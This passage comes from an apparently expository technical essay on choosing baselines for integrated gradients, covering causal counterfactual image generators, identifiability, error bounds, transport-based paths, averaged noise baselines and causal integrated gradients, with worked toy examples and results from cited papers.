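where x is the original image, z is its code and μ is the picture the decoder draws. VAE pictures tend to be blurry, but only the difference between two of them enters the formula, so the original image keeps its fine detail. This suits IG well. If x̃ is the baseline, a pixel's distance from it is just the change that the decoder predicts, and a pixel that the decoder leaves alone gets no credit.

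### Explaining classifiers with altered images

A year before that, Parafita and Vitrià had proposed explaining image classifiers with causal counterfactuals, but they couldn't find a good enough image generator. The face editors they tried did worse when changing more features at once. They also blamed how such editors are trained, because a generator penalized for unrealistic pictures may fail to put a moustache on a woman, or may make her face more masculine to fit the moustache.

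They therefore used 3D Shapes instead of a generator. This collection of 480,000 computer-made scenes contains every combination of six factors, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of an object, so they could look up any counterfactual image. They invented a causal graph in which a coin toss, called the type, influenced some of the factors, and trained a classifier to guess the type from the picture. For one picture that it got wrong, they tried every value of every factor and averaged the classifier's score over 100 samples each time. Only changing the floor's hue could correct the error. The hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and one between 0.6 and 0.9 would have led to the right answer. This demonstrates the procedure clearly, but it explains only one picture, and real photographs don't come with images of every alternative.

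Parafita and Vitrià also skip abduction and redraw everything that the changed factor affects, the shortcut that gave the wrong answer for the tall plant. They do this because, when a variable has several categories, there are many equally good ways to turn random noise into a category, and keeping the noise would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice among them. That worry is justified, but redrawing gives a result about similar cases rather than this one.

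Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, do carry out abduction. Their counterfactual is

x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

where the encoder E infers the writing style from a digit x with attributes a, and the generator G redraws the digit in that style with new attributes a′. They varied thickness, brightness and slant, and computed a pixel attribution map for each version. As they thickened a 4, regions that had counted for "4" and against "9" swapped roles, which suggests that the classifier confuses thick 4s with 9s. They also found that thicker digits needed fewer of their pixels to keep the right label. But thicker strokes are also brighter in these data, and they suspect that the brightness was responsible. This is the fertiliser problem again: the intervention changes two things, and the total effect doesn't reveal which of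 them mattered.

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues explained each altered digit separately and did not use one as the baseline for another. In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) compared a classifier's scores for an image and its counterfactual, and divided the difference among attributes instead of pixels. In one example, the attractiveness score for a face fell from 0.73 to 0.12 after they made the person older, balder and more masculine, with less make-up and less blond hair. They used Shapley values to attribute 0.34 of the fall to baldness and 0.28 to age. Their generator learned its edits without a causal graph, so making a face balder might also make it older. They list a causal version as future work. A causal baseline method would combine their way of dividing the difference with the causal counterfactuals of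 Taylor-Melanson and colleagues.

### Changing a property gradually

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one property of an image in small steps and watch the output. They use image-editing models that follow written instructions, for example to darken a dog's fur, and have a setting for how strongly to apply them. Raising the setting gives a series of pictures from light fur to dark. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the slope along the series:

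E[|∇ₓF|] = (1/n) Σₓ |∂F/∂x|

Here x is the strength of the edit, F is the network's output and n is the number of pictures. To check that a score isn't just noise, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled outputs score as well.

Three networks were trained to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the prediction of both biased networks but not that of the ordinary one. The scores for this image barely differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Averaged over all the dark cats in the test set, the gap was much wider, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015. The shuffle test didn't help to separate the networks, since even a background effect of 0.00006 passed it.

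Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and heatmaps predict whether an edit will change the network's answer. For the two biased networks, their score was right 84 and 82 percent of the time, while IG was right 65 and 64 percent of the time. The comparison gives their score an advantage because they compute it from the network's outputs during that same edit. The heatmap methods relied on how much the map changed between the first picture and the last.

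The score uses the size of each slope, so it can detect effects that cancel out. In the paper's example, a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier might predict an older age when the hair is grey and a younger one again when it is platinum white, so comparing only the outputs for brown and white hair would show no effect. However, the scores have no sign and don't add up to the difference between two outputs, so they can't replace IG's attributions.

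The paper places its method at the level of interventions, below counterfactuals. The editing model has no causal graph and sometimes changes the wrong thing, although anyone can check this by looking at the pictures. The last experiment avoids the editor by using photographs of three toy animals on a turntable. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, gave the correct name its highest score when the animal stood sideways. Here the alternative image is a real photograph of the same object, which is as good as a counterfactual can be, but a patient's disease can't be varied the way a toy's angle can.

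### What the causal model has to get right

A generated counterfactual is only as accurate as the causal graph used to generate it. If X1 were the length of the plant's stake instead of its fertiliser, as in the earlier example, the right baseline would be (0, 3).

The calculation also assumes that no hidden common cause connects the variables. Suppose a unit of fertiliser adds only 1 to the height, and the gardener gives more of it to plants in good soil, so that U = X1 + V with V unrelated to X1. The measurements then follow X2 = 2·X1 + V, which has the same form as the original equation. Using that equation to predict the height without fertiliser would again give the baseline (0, 1) for our plant. But our plant has V = 1 and U = 2, and removing the fertiliser doesn't change the soil, so the plant would have grown to 2. The true effect is 1, half of what IG would report.

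Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, measured a similar problem in images. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own typical hue, trained a VAE on them, and used it to change the digit while keeping the colour. The hue was off by 10.7 percent of the colour scale on average, compared with 1.3 percent after training on randomly coloured digits. Resampling the training data to weaken the link between digit and hue reduced the error only to 6.4 percent, because some combinations of the two never occurred. When 1 percent of the training digits had a random colour, resampling reduced the error to 2.3 percent.

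That is encouraging for cases like the hospital's marker on diseased scans. A few exceptions may be enough to teach a generator that disease and marker are separate. But someone has to know about the marker and record it for every scan, because resampling by a variable requires it to be in the data.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Even a correct graph with no hidden common causes may not determine the counterfactual. Let X and U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, where we can see X but not U. In one model, Y = U, and in the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

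| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 when we observe X = 0 or X = 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 0 or to 1 | ½ | ½ |
| U, given that X = 1 and Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y for that case if X had been 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting Y doesn't distinguish the models either, since X remains a fair coin in both. The models agree on every observation and every experiment but imply opposite counterfactual outcomes. If a classifier outputs Y, the counterfactual baseline is (0, 1) under one model and (0, 0) under the other, so the difference in output that IG attributes to the inputs is either 0 or 1.

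The example is close to one by Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents it as a bet. In one game you win if you call a coin toss correctly, and in the other you win on heads whatever you call. You win half the time in both, but a different call would have changed the result only in the first game. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows that a system built from m pairs of this sort has 2ᵐ possible sets of counterfactual answers, or 1,024 for ten pairs, even if you know the result of every experiment that fixes variables.

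The garden has the same problem as the coins. With U equal to 0, 1 or 2, unfertilised plants have heights of 0, 1 and 2, and plants with one unit of fertiliser have heights of 2, 3 and 4. The equation X2 = 2·X1 + U fits these heights. They also fit a second garden, where the fertilised height is still 2 + U but the unfertilised height is 2 − U, so the seeds that do best with fertiliser do worst without it. For the plant (1, 4), the baseline is (0, 2) in the first garden and (0, 0) in the second, so the effect of fertiliser is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. A randomised trial couldn't show which garden we have, because the same seed can't be grown both with and without fertiliser. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that equations with unobserved factors can't be tested without further, untestable assumptions.

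A learned prior like the one in DeepPrior-EG can't determine which baseline is right either. All four combinations of X and Y have probability ¼, so the two candidate baselines would be equally realistic under a density fitted to the data. A prior can even do harm when the right counterfactual is rare, like the woman with the moustache.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

A counterfactual is identifiable if every causal model under consideration that fits the data gives the same answer. For a single number such as height, this holds if the graph is known, there are no hidden common causes, and the variable always rises with its background factor. The last condition rules out the garden with the reversed seeds, because it implies that a plant taller than its equally fertilised neighbours would also have been taller if none of them had been fertilised.

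Images have thousands of dimensions, so "rises" has no obvious meaning for them. Even a network that can run exactly backwards may match a sick patient with somebody else's healthy anatomy. The background factors typically form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a rotation. A network could rotate the cloud for sick patients only and still generate the right sick and healthy scans, but every sick patient would be mismatched.

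De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend the idea of a rising function to images. They require the map f from background factors to images to satisfy

⟨f(u₁) − f(u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0

for any two background factors u₁ and u₂ and the same parents. The brackets multiply the two differences number by number and add up the results, so the condition means that the images never differ in a direction opposed to the difference in their background factors. Among all maps that produce the right distribution of images, they take the one that moves points the least in total, measured by squared distance. Under some smoothness conditions and for a fixed distribution of background factors, only one such map exists, which makes the counterfactual unique.

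Although the counterfactual is unique, it may not be correct. The theorem gives the right counterfactual if the real process works like a least-movement map, and I know of no anatomical reason why disease should. But it does provide an explicit assumption that people can argue about, which earlier image generators lacked.

The paper tests the method on ellipses, where the exact counterfactuals are known. Given one point on an ellipse, the model has to predict where the other points lie. An earlier flow model had an average error of 607 percent, compared with 0.76 percent for the new one. But the same kind of flow without the least-movement condition has an error of 2.3 percent, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the theorem.

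De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared their model with the one from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) on chest X-rays. They changed the patient's recorded race, then had a separate classifier predict race from the generated scans. The classifier's accuracy measure differed from its value on real scans by 0.05 points with their model and by 8.64 with the older one. For age, the older model did better after every type of intervention. They warn that good scores of this kind are not evidence of causal validity.

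Many recent systems start from a large pretrained image generator. They run it backwards to find an internal state that reproduces the picture, then forwards again with new attributes. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this inversion and distinguishes it from abduction, which infers the background factors of a stated causal model and is as trustworthy as that model's assumptions. Inversion numerically finds a state that reproduces the picture, but guarantees nothing about causes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds a causal graph to a pretrained generator, likewise acknowledges that recovering the original image well does not amount to identifiability.

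### Three tests for a generator

True counterfactual images are almost never available, so Monteiro and colleagues test for properties that every correct counterfactual must have. They write the generator as a function f(x, p, p*) of an image x, its actual parents p and the new parents p*.

- Composition: changing nothing must return the original, so f(x, p, p) = x.
- Effectiveness: the new image must show the requested values. A separate classifier usually checks this.
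- Reversibility: changing a cause and then changing it back must restore the original, so f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p) = x. This applies only if the image determines its background factors.

The table gives some of their results for the randomly coloured digits when the digit is changed. Composition and reversibility are average pixel distances from the original, so lower is better.

| Generator | Composition | Correct new digit | Reversibility |
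|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| VAE that ignores the original image | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Ordinary VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

A generator that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the tests, so the tests only make sense together. Improving one score can also worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues used a VAE with 42 layers of code on photographs of faces. When they kept all 42 layers from the original, the composition error was 3.7 and the effectiveness score was 0.85 out of 1. Keeping only 8 raised effectiveness to 0.93 but increased the composition error to 20.9.

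If the effectiveness test uses the classifier being explained, it only checks whether the generator has changed that classifier's decision, so a decision counterfactual would pass. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) also checks whether attributes that should stay the same, such as sex and age, have changed.

Monteiro and colleagues cite theorems by which these three properties together characterise counterfactuals in any causal model. Testing for them can show that a generator is bad, but it can't show which of two models is right if both pass. The two coin models disagree about counterfactuals, yet both pass all three tests perfectly. If X stays the same, so does Y. If we change X, it takes its new value. If we change X and then change it back, Y either never moves or flips twice, depending on the model, and ends where it started.

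Current generators still fall short of perfect scores. Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared inversion with a method that moves directly from the old image to the new one, asking each for brain scans with much larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. Inversion produced 82 percent of the requested enlargement and the direct method 47 percent. But when each method enlarged the ventricles and then restored them, the scans from inversion differed from the originals by 0.43 on a scale of perceived difference, compared with 0.05 for the direct method. Inversion also produced unstable results for 15 of the 273 scans, and the direct method for none.

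Both faults would affect an attribution. A baseline with only half of the requested change leaves out part of the cause's effect, and a baseline that also alters the rest of the brain adds differences that the cause didn't produce. Checking completeness would not reveal either fault, because completeness holds for any baseline.

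## Integrating gradients from the baseline to the input

Every generator produces flawed baselines, and integrated gradients (IG) passes some of the flaws on to the attribution map. Alexander Geiger and colleagues proved two results about how much it passes on, one for a perfect counterfactual baseline and one for an approximate one. They kept IG's straight line from the baseline to the input. Several other recent methods replace that line with a curve produced by a generative model, but experiments from November 2026 suggest that computing the curve is mostly wasted effort.

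### A perfect baseline

Geiger and colleagues call a baseline perfect (CF\*) if it produces a neutral model output and differs from the input only in the features causally responsible for the prediction. For a diseased scan, this would be the same scan with the diseased pixels made healthy. They prove that IG from CF\* assigns zero attribution to every unchanged pixel, and that the attributions of the changed pixels add up to f(x) − f(CF\*).

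The proof is short. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − CF\*ᵢ) × (average slope of f for feature i along the line)

If feature i is unchanged, the first factor is 0, so its attribution is 0. By completeness, the attributions of the changed features must sum to the whole difference in output.

This proof does not require the baseline to be neutral, healthy or causal. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that IG gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, which also causes baseline blindness. The zero is a useful guarantee when the unchanged pixels deserve no attribution but a defect when they deserve some, and the formula cannot distinguish these cases.

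The generator therefore determines which pixels can receive credit, and the classifier's slopes determine only how much each changed pixel gets. For example, the last step of the diffusion method restores most of the original wherever the model made only a small change. If this step keeps a tenth of the change at some pixel, the pixel's distance from the baseline shrinks to a tenth, and its credit shrinks about as much unless the average slope also changes. Some of the tidiness of the diffusion maps may come from this step, which doesn't involve the classifier. One could measure how much by applying the same step to the VAE's counterfactuals.

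A pixel can also get zero credit even when the network relies on it. Suppose the model in the earlier X-ray example instead multiplies the shadow S by the hospital's marker M, so it outputs 1 only when both are present. For a patient with both, the right counterfactual is (S, M) = (0, 1). The slope for S equals M, which is 1 all along the line, so the shadow gets a credit of 1 and the marker gets 0. But without the marker, the model would output 0 and miss this patient's disease.

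### An approximate baseline

The second result covers a baseline b that misses CF\* by a distance δ, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences:

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF\*)‖ ≤ C·δ, where C = (L/2)·‖x − CF\*‖ + G

G is the largest slope for any single feature along the lines. L limits how fast the slopes change, so the gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most L·d.

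To derive this, write A(b) for the list of average slopes on the line from b to x. IG multiplies this list, feature by feature, by x − b. The error then splits into two parts:

(x − CF\*)·[A(b) − A(CF\*)] + (CF\* − b)·A(b)

The left-hand term comes from averaging the slopes along the wrong line. Both lines end at x, so a fraction α of the way along, they are (1 − α)δ apart and their gradients differ by at most L(1 − α)δ. This bound averages Lδ/2 over the whole line and is multiplied by the distance from x to CF\*. The right-hand term comes from measuring each feature's change from the wrong starting value. These errors have total size δ, and each is multiplied by a slope of at most G.

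For example, let f = x₁² + x₁, which does not depend on the second feature. Let x = (1, 0) and CF\* = (0, 0). The slope for x₁ is 2x₁ + 1, which rises from 1 to 3 along the line from CF\* to x. This gives G = 3 and L = 2. The distance from x to CF\* is 1, so C = (2/2)·1 + 3 = 4. IG from CF\* gives (2, 0).

| Baseline | Distance from CF\* | Bound on the error | IG | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
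| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | (1.89, 0) | 0.11 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0), the input itself | 1 | 4 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 6 | (2, 0) | 0 |

Every error is within its bound, but the bounds are a poor guide to which baselines have larger errors. The baseline furthest from CF\* has no error, because it differs from CF\* only in a feature that the model ignores. The result guarantees only that the worst case improves as the counterfactual approaches the true one, although Geiger and colleagues write in an appendix that it guarantees continuous improvement.

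The third row is more awkward, because using the diseased scan as its own baseline produces a blank map. Yet if the disease is subtle, this scan is much closer to CF\* than a black image is, so its bound is lower. A generator that barely alters the scan would therefore look good by this standard, unless someone also checked the model's score at the baseline.

Nobody can compute the bound for a real scan either, because CF\* and L are both unknown. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which makes similar assumptions in its proofs, notes that the exact constants of deep networks are intractable to compute.

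For networks built from ReLU, a finite L may not exist, because the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Take f = max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute, and the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, −0.01), x₁ is larger all along the path and gets all the credit, so IG gives (1, 0). From (−0.01, 0), it gives (0, 1). Moving the baseline by about 0.014 reverses the explanation. Lundstrom and colleagues found that IG can be just as sensitive to small changes in the input. The usual remedy is to blur the function slightly with Gaussian noise, but the guarantee then applies to the blurred function instead of the network. Geiger and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, which normally has smooth activations, so their bound probably holds with some unknown constant.

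Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. The maps got worse as the baseline moved away from the exact counterfactual in the artificial-tumour test, and as noise degraded the counterfactuals for real scans. They also scored each counterfactual by how closely its features resembled those of the five nearest healthy scans. Closer resemblance went with less stray attribution in five of the six combinations of generator and scan type. The exception was the diffusion model on chest X-rays.

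On these scans, a closer baseline usually gave a cleaner map. This doesn't test the inequality itself, because the maps were compared with an outlined region rather than with the map from CF\*.

### What a curved path can change

A path from a baseline x′ to an input x can always be written as a straight line plus a detour:

γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) + ξ(t), where ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and ξ(t) is the detour. Kavak and Wachinger call this the baseline–path decomposition. It separates the choice of baseline from the choice of path, which many methods combine. Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe method and IG² both change the baseline and the path, so we can't tell from a better overall score which change helped.

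On a curved path, a feature's credit is its slope times its small movement, added up along the way:

Φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

The credits add up to f(x) − f(x′) along any path from the baseline x′ to the input x, so changing the path can only move credit between features. This happens only where features interact. Without interactions, the slope of f with respect to a feature depends only on that feature's value, so its credit is the same on every path.

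When features interact, a graph can show how much credit shifts between them when the integration path changes. Let f = x₁ · x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature ½. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. On a graph of x₂ against x₁, the two paths enclose a triangle with an area of ½, which equals the credit that moved from x₁ to x₂. If the model were 0.1 · x₁ · x₂, the same change of path would move only 0.05, so the path matters little where the interaction is weak.

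A detour can also break the guarantee that unchanged features get no credit. In the X-ray model that multiplies shadow and marker, suppose the path from (0, 1) to (1, 1) erases the marker, adds the shadow and then restores the marker. The output stays at 0 until the last step, so the marker gets a credit of 1 and the shadow gets 0. The path has the right endpoints and the credits add up to the change in output, but the straight line would give the shadow 1 and the marker 0.

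Kavak and Wachinger note that this can't happen if each feature only ever moves from its baseline value towards its input value, as in Guided IG. A generative model, however, can change a pixel midway and then change it back. Unless something like a causal graph justifies the order of the changes, it is hard to see why the path the model takes should determine which features get the credit.

The axioms usually cited in favour of IG don't settle the matter. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of axioms, relying on a theorem about sharing costs. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because it assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost, whereas raising a pixel's value can lower a network's output. Methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the listed axioms,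 so excluding them requires another axiom.

### The case for transport paths

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, make the best-developed argument for letting a generative model choose the path. They start from optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least effort. Here one distribution is random noise and the other is real images. Among all the flows that turn the noise into the images, they would choose the one with the lowest kinetic action, which is the average squared speed over all images and times:

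𝒜 = ∫₀¹ E‖v(xₜ, t)‖² dt

where v is the velocity of the image xₜ at time t. To explain a picture, one follows the flow backwards until the picture has become noise, uses that noise image as the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the route. The appeal is that the classifier plays no part in choosing the route, so its own quirks can't shape the path used to explain it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that once the path is fixed, a set of plausible axioms leaves only the formula for Φᵢ above. On their account, the path is the choice that remains.

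Nobody can compute the ideal flow for images, but Rectified Flow, a network trained to predict the direction from a noise image to a picture, approximates it. Reflow is a second round of training on the pairs the first network produced, which tends to straighten the routes. After Reflow, attribution maps from separately trained generators agreed much better. Their average similarity rose from 0.716 to 0.911, and the correlation between their pixel rankings rose from 0.662 to 0.882.

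This is a real improvement, but maps that agree with each other aren't necessarily faithful to the model. The straighter routes may not explain the improvement, because reflow also changes which noise image is paired with which picture. Reflow also solves a problem that generators create, since IG from a black picture uses no generator and gives the same map every time.

The theory undermines the case for curved paths. In optimal transport with squared distances, each noise image moves to its picture in a straight line at constant speed. The ideal method is therefore ordinary IG with a particular noise image as the baseline, as both Zhang and colleagues and Kavak and Wachinger point out. Transport contributes only the pairing of noise images with pictures.

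Zhang and colleagues checked this on a subset of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, blurred fill | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from its usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Learned path from the recovered noise image | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Straight line from the same noise image | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

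The straight line is slightly better on both deletion scores and slightly worse on insertion. It keeps most of the improvement over the usual baseline, and they accept that the curve gave no consistent advantage.

Transport might be more useful for counterfactuals if the flow started from healthy scans instead of noise. The pairing would then match diseased scans with healthy ones so as to minimize total movement, much like the maps of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues in the last section. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found conditions under which transport recovers true causal counterfactuals. But their own image experiments all start from noise, and disease may not meet those conditions.

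They also show how the number of steps affects the error. A computer sums gradients at K points, so the attributions don't add up exactly to the true total. In their test on bird photographs, the average error was 19.3 percent of the total with 10 steps, 5.3 percent with 50 and 1.3 percent with 200. For smooth models, they prove that the error is at most M·V²/(2K), where V is the length of the path and M limits how fast the gradient changes. A nearby baseline therefore has a modest but definite advantage. Because the length is squared, a counterfactual a tenth as far from the input as a black image needs only a hundredth as many steps for the same error bound.

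### Straight lines, shuffled baselines and plain noise

Kavak and Wachinger tested the components of such methods separately on a larger scale, using three image collections, two networks and nine measures. One collection has no outlined objects, so it has no localization scores, leaving 48 comparisons for each change they made. They used two generators, PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and an older diffusion model with more strongly curved paths. They ran each generator backwards from a photograph to recover a noise image, which they used as the baseline.

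They then simplified the method in three steps. First, they replaced the path with a straight line between the same endpoints. Next, they shuffled the recovered noise images so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's noise image. Finally, they discarded the generator and sampled a new noise image. The table shows how many comparisons had a statistically significant winner.

| Simpler version against fuller version | Generator | Simpler wins | No clear winner | Fuller wins |
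|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled against own noise image, both on straight lines | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One fresh noise image against the whole generated method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

Straightening clearly helped with the diffusion model. The average deletion score improved from 0.156 to 0.137, and the correlation between credits and drops in the score rose from 0.029 to 0.067. With PixelDiT, the generated path won slightly more comparisons than the straight line, so Kavak and Wachinger slightly overstate the result when they say that straightening preserves or improves quality. But six of the generated path's 13 wins came from a single measure, and such a small advantage hardly justifies running a large generator for every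 image.

More surprisingly, shuffling improved deletion scores in all 12 combinations of generator, image collection and network. If a photograph's own noise image contained something useful for explaining it, replacing that noise image with another photograph's should have worsened the scores.

The method they recommend is Expected Gaussian IG:

(1/M) · Σₘ IG(x, clip(zₘ, −1, 1))

Each zₘ is a new image whose colour values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for full brightness. Clipping sets values beyond either end to that end. A fully black value in the photograph therefore matches the baseline in about 16 percent of draws, whereas it would always match a black baseline, so most of the baseline blindness disappears.

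With M = 16, this is the averaged noise method that ranked first of 15 on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Going from one draw to 16 raised the correlation with drops in the score from 0.074 to 0.207 and improved deletion from 0.127 to 0.090. Varying the baseline helped more than varying the path. Averaging over 16 random paths from a single noise image, with the same compute, gave a correlation of 0.078 and a deletion score of 0.099, and did worse in 40 of 48 comparisons.

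The ranking warrants some caution because the 16-draw version needs 16 times as many gradient evaluations as a single generated path, and Kavak and Wachinger didn't try averaging over 16 generated baselines. The 16-draw version's lead over the generators may come more from the averaging than from the Gaussian noise. However, the generators also lost the fairer comparison with one fresh noise image.

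The tests also favour this baseline, because they replace removed pixels with a colour close to the noise's average. They use the average colour of the image collection, which for ImageNet is slightly darker than mid-grey, and the noise averages exactly mid-grey. In a linear model with slope wᵢ, replacing pixel i with a value r changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), while averaged IG gives the pixel wᵢ times its difference from the average baseline, so the two agree when the average baseline is r. This hardly affects the comparison with the generated paths, which also start from noise. But a counterfactual baseline would score worse in such a test, because it gives no attribution to healthy tissue that the test then replaces with grey.

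### Averaging over several counterfactuals

If averaging helps so much with noise, it might help with counterfactuals too. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using 50 counterfactuals per scan as the baselines for expected gradients (EG). For the VAE, they made small random changes to the final latent code and decoded each result. For the diffusion model, they added fresh noise at every denoising step. The table shows the share of attribution outside the diseased region, so lower is better.

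| Generator | Counterfactuals | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion | 50 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 50 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Averaging the maps from fifty counterfactuals gave almost the same result as using one, probably because the counterfactuals were so similar. Suppose the error in each map has a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance v². Averaging n maps leaves an error variance of s² + v²/n. If s² is 0.9 and v² is 0.1, averaging 50 maps reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.902. If the errors were entirely independent, it would fall to 0.02. The 50 healthy versions of one patient share the generator's errors about that patient, whereas noise images are drawn independently.

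Baselines that vary only along the line to the input add even less. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that averaging IG over such baselines equals computing it once with different weights on the slopes. If all positions on the line are equally likely, the weight grows steadily from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated function from the first section, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, this lowers the credit for x = 2 from 1 to 0.25, because the flat stretch gets the larger weights. A set of counterfactuals that removed the disease to varying degrees would similarly understate its effect.

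Averaging can also hide a disagreement. In the two gardens that no experiment can tell apart, fertiliser's effect on the same plant was 2 in one and 4 in the other. The average of 3 is wrong in both, so it would be better to report both effects.

### Controls for counterfactual baselines

The shuffling result doesn't refute the medical findings. The shuffled baselines were noise images recovered from photographs, with no recognizable object or healthy anatomy in them, so exchanging them lost little. Exchanging two patients' counterfactuals would also exchange their anatomy. Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge that generative models may be valuable where an explanation needs a meaningful counterfactual. But a generated counterfactual differs from a black image in several ways at once, and the same kind of step-by-step comparison would show which of them matter.

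Geiger and colleagues used straight paths throughout, so a curved path can't explain their gains. They also tested Guided IG, which changes the path. On all three types of scan, the share of its attribution that fell outside the diseased region matched that of ordinary IG from a black image to two decimal places.

The closest test to shuffling used a random healthy scan from the training set as the baseline. This put 0.83, 0.94 and 0.75 of the attribution outside the region on manometry, X-rays and brain scans, which is clearly worse than either generator. This was the earlier evidence that resemblance to the patient matters, but the random scans were real and the counterfactuals were generated, so the baselines differed in more than their resemblance to the patient. A cleaner test would give each patient a counterfactual generated for somebody else. If the maps stayed just as good, resemblance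 to the patient couldn't be the explanation.

The noise control is even weaker, because Geiger and colleagues tried only a single image of uniform noise. It did badly, at 0.92, 0.94 and 0.82, but a single draw of any kind might do badly. Averaged Gaussian noise with the same number of gradient evaluations would be a fairer comparison. Averaging may not close the gap, because on everyday photographs, going from one draw to 16 improved localization much less than faithfulness. The share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that fell on the object rose only from 0.77 to 0.80. Even if averaging did close the gap, a comparison with noise would mean little to a doctor.

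## Assigning credit when some features cause others

Even a correct baseline can leave a cause without credit. For the fertilised plant at (1, 3), integrated gradients (IG) from the correct baseline (0, 1) gives all the credit to height and none to fertiliser. A curved path would give the same result, because the model's gradient with respect to fertiliser is zero everywhere.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) pass the credit back from height to fertiliser in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Their method, CIG, needs a graph of which features cause which, and learns the equations from data. They developed it for genetics, where IG tends to credit the genes that respond to a signal more than the genes that control them.

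### How causal integrated gradients works

CIG takes four steps:

1. Fit a regression model s that predicts each feature from its direct causes, or parents. For the plants, the regression finds that each unit of fertiliser adds 2 to the height.
2. Treat whatever the regression can't predict as a residual h that is simply added on, so that xᵢ = sᵢ(parents of i) + hᵢ. A feature without parents is all residual.
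3. Move along the straight line from baseline to input, as IG does, and record how much of each feature's change comes from its residual.
4. Use the chain rule to pass the rest of the credit back to the parents.

The attribution to feature i is then

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ) · (∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα

where F is the model and j runs over the features that i directly causes. The first term is the direct part, which is the model's slope for feature i times the change that i's parents don't account for. The second is the indirect part, which follows a change in i to each feature it causes, and from there to the output.

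In the plant example, fertiliser is X1, height is X2 = 2·X1 + U, and the model is F = X2. On the line from (0, 1) to (1, 3), fertiliser is α and height is 1 + 2α. The residual U stays constant at 1 + 2α − 2α = 1, so height gets 0. Fertiliser has no direct part because the model doesn't use it, but its indirect part is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

Along the path from (0, 0), height is 3α and the residual is 3α − 2α = α. The residual rises by 1, so height gets a credit of 1 and fertiliser again gets 2. The table also includes a third baseline, an unfertilised plant of the same height.

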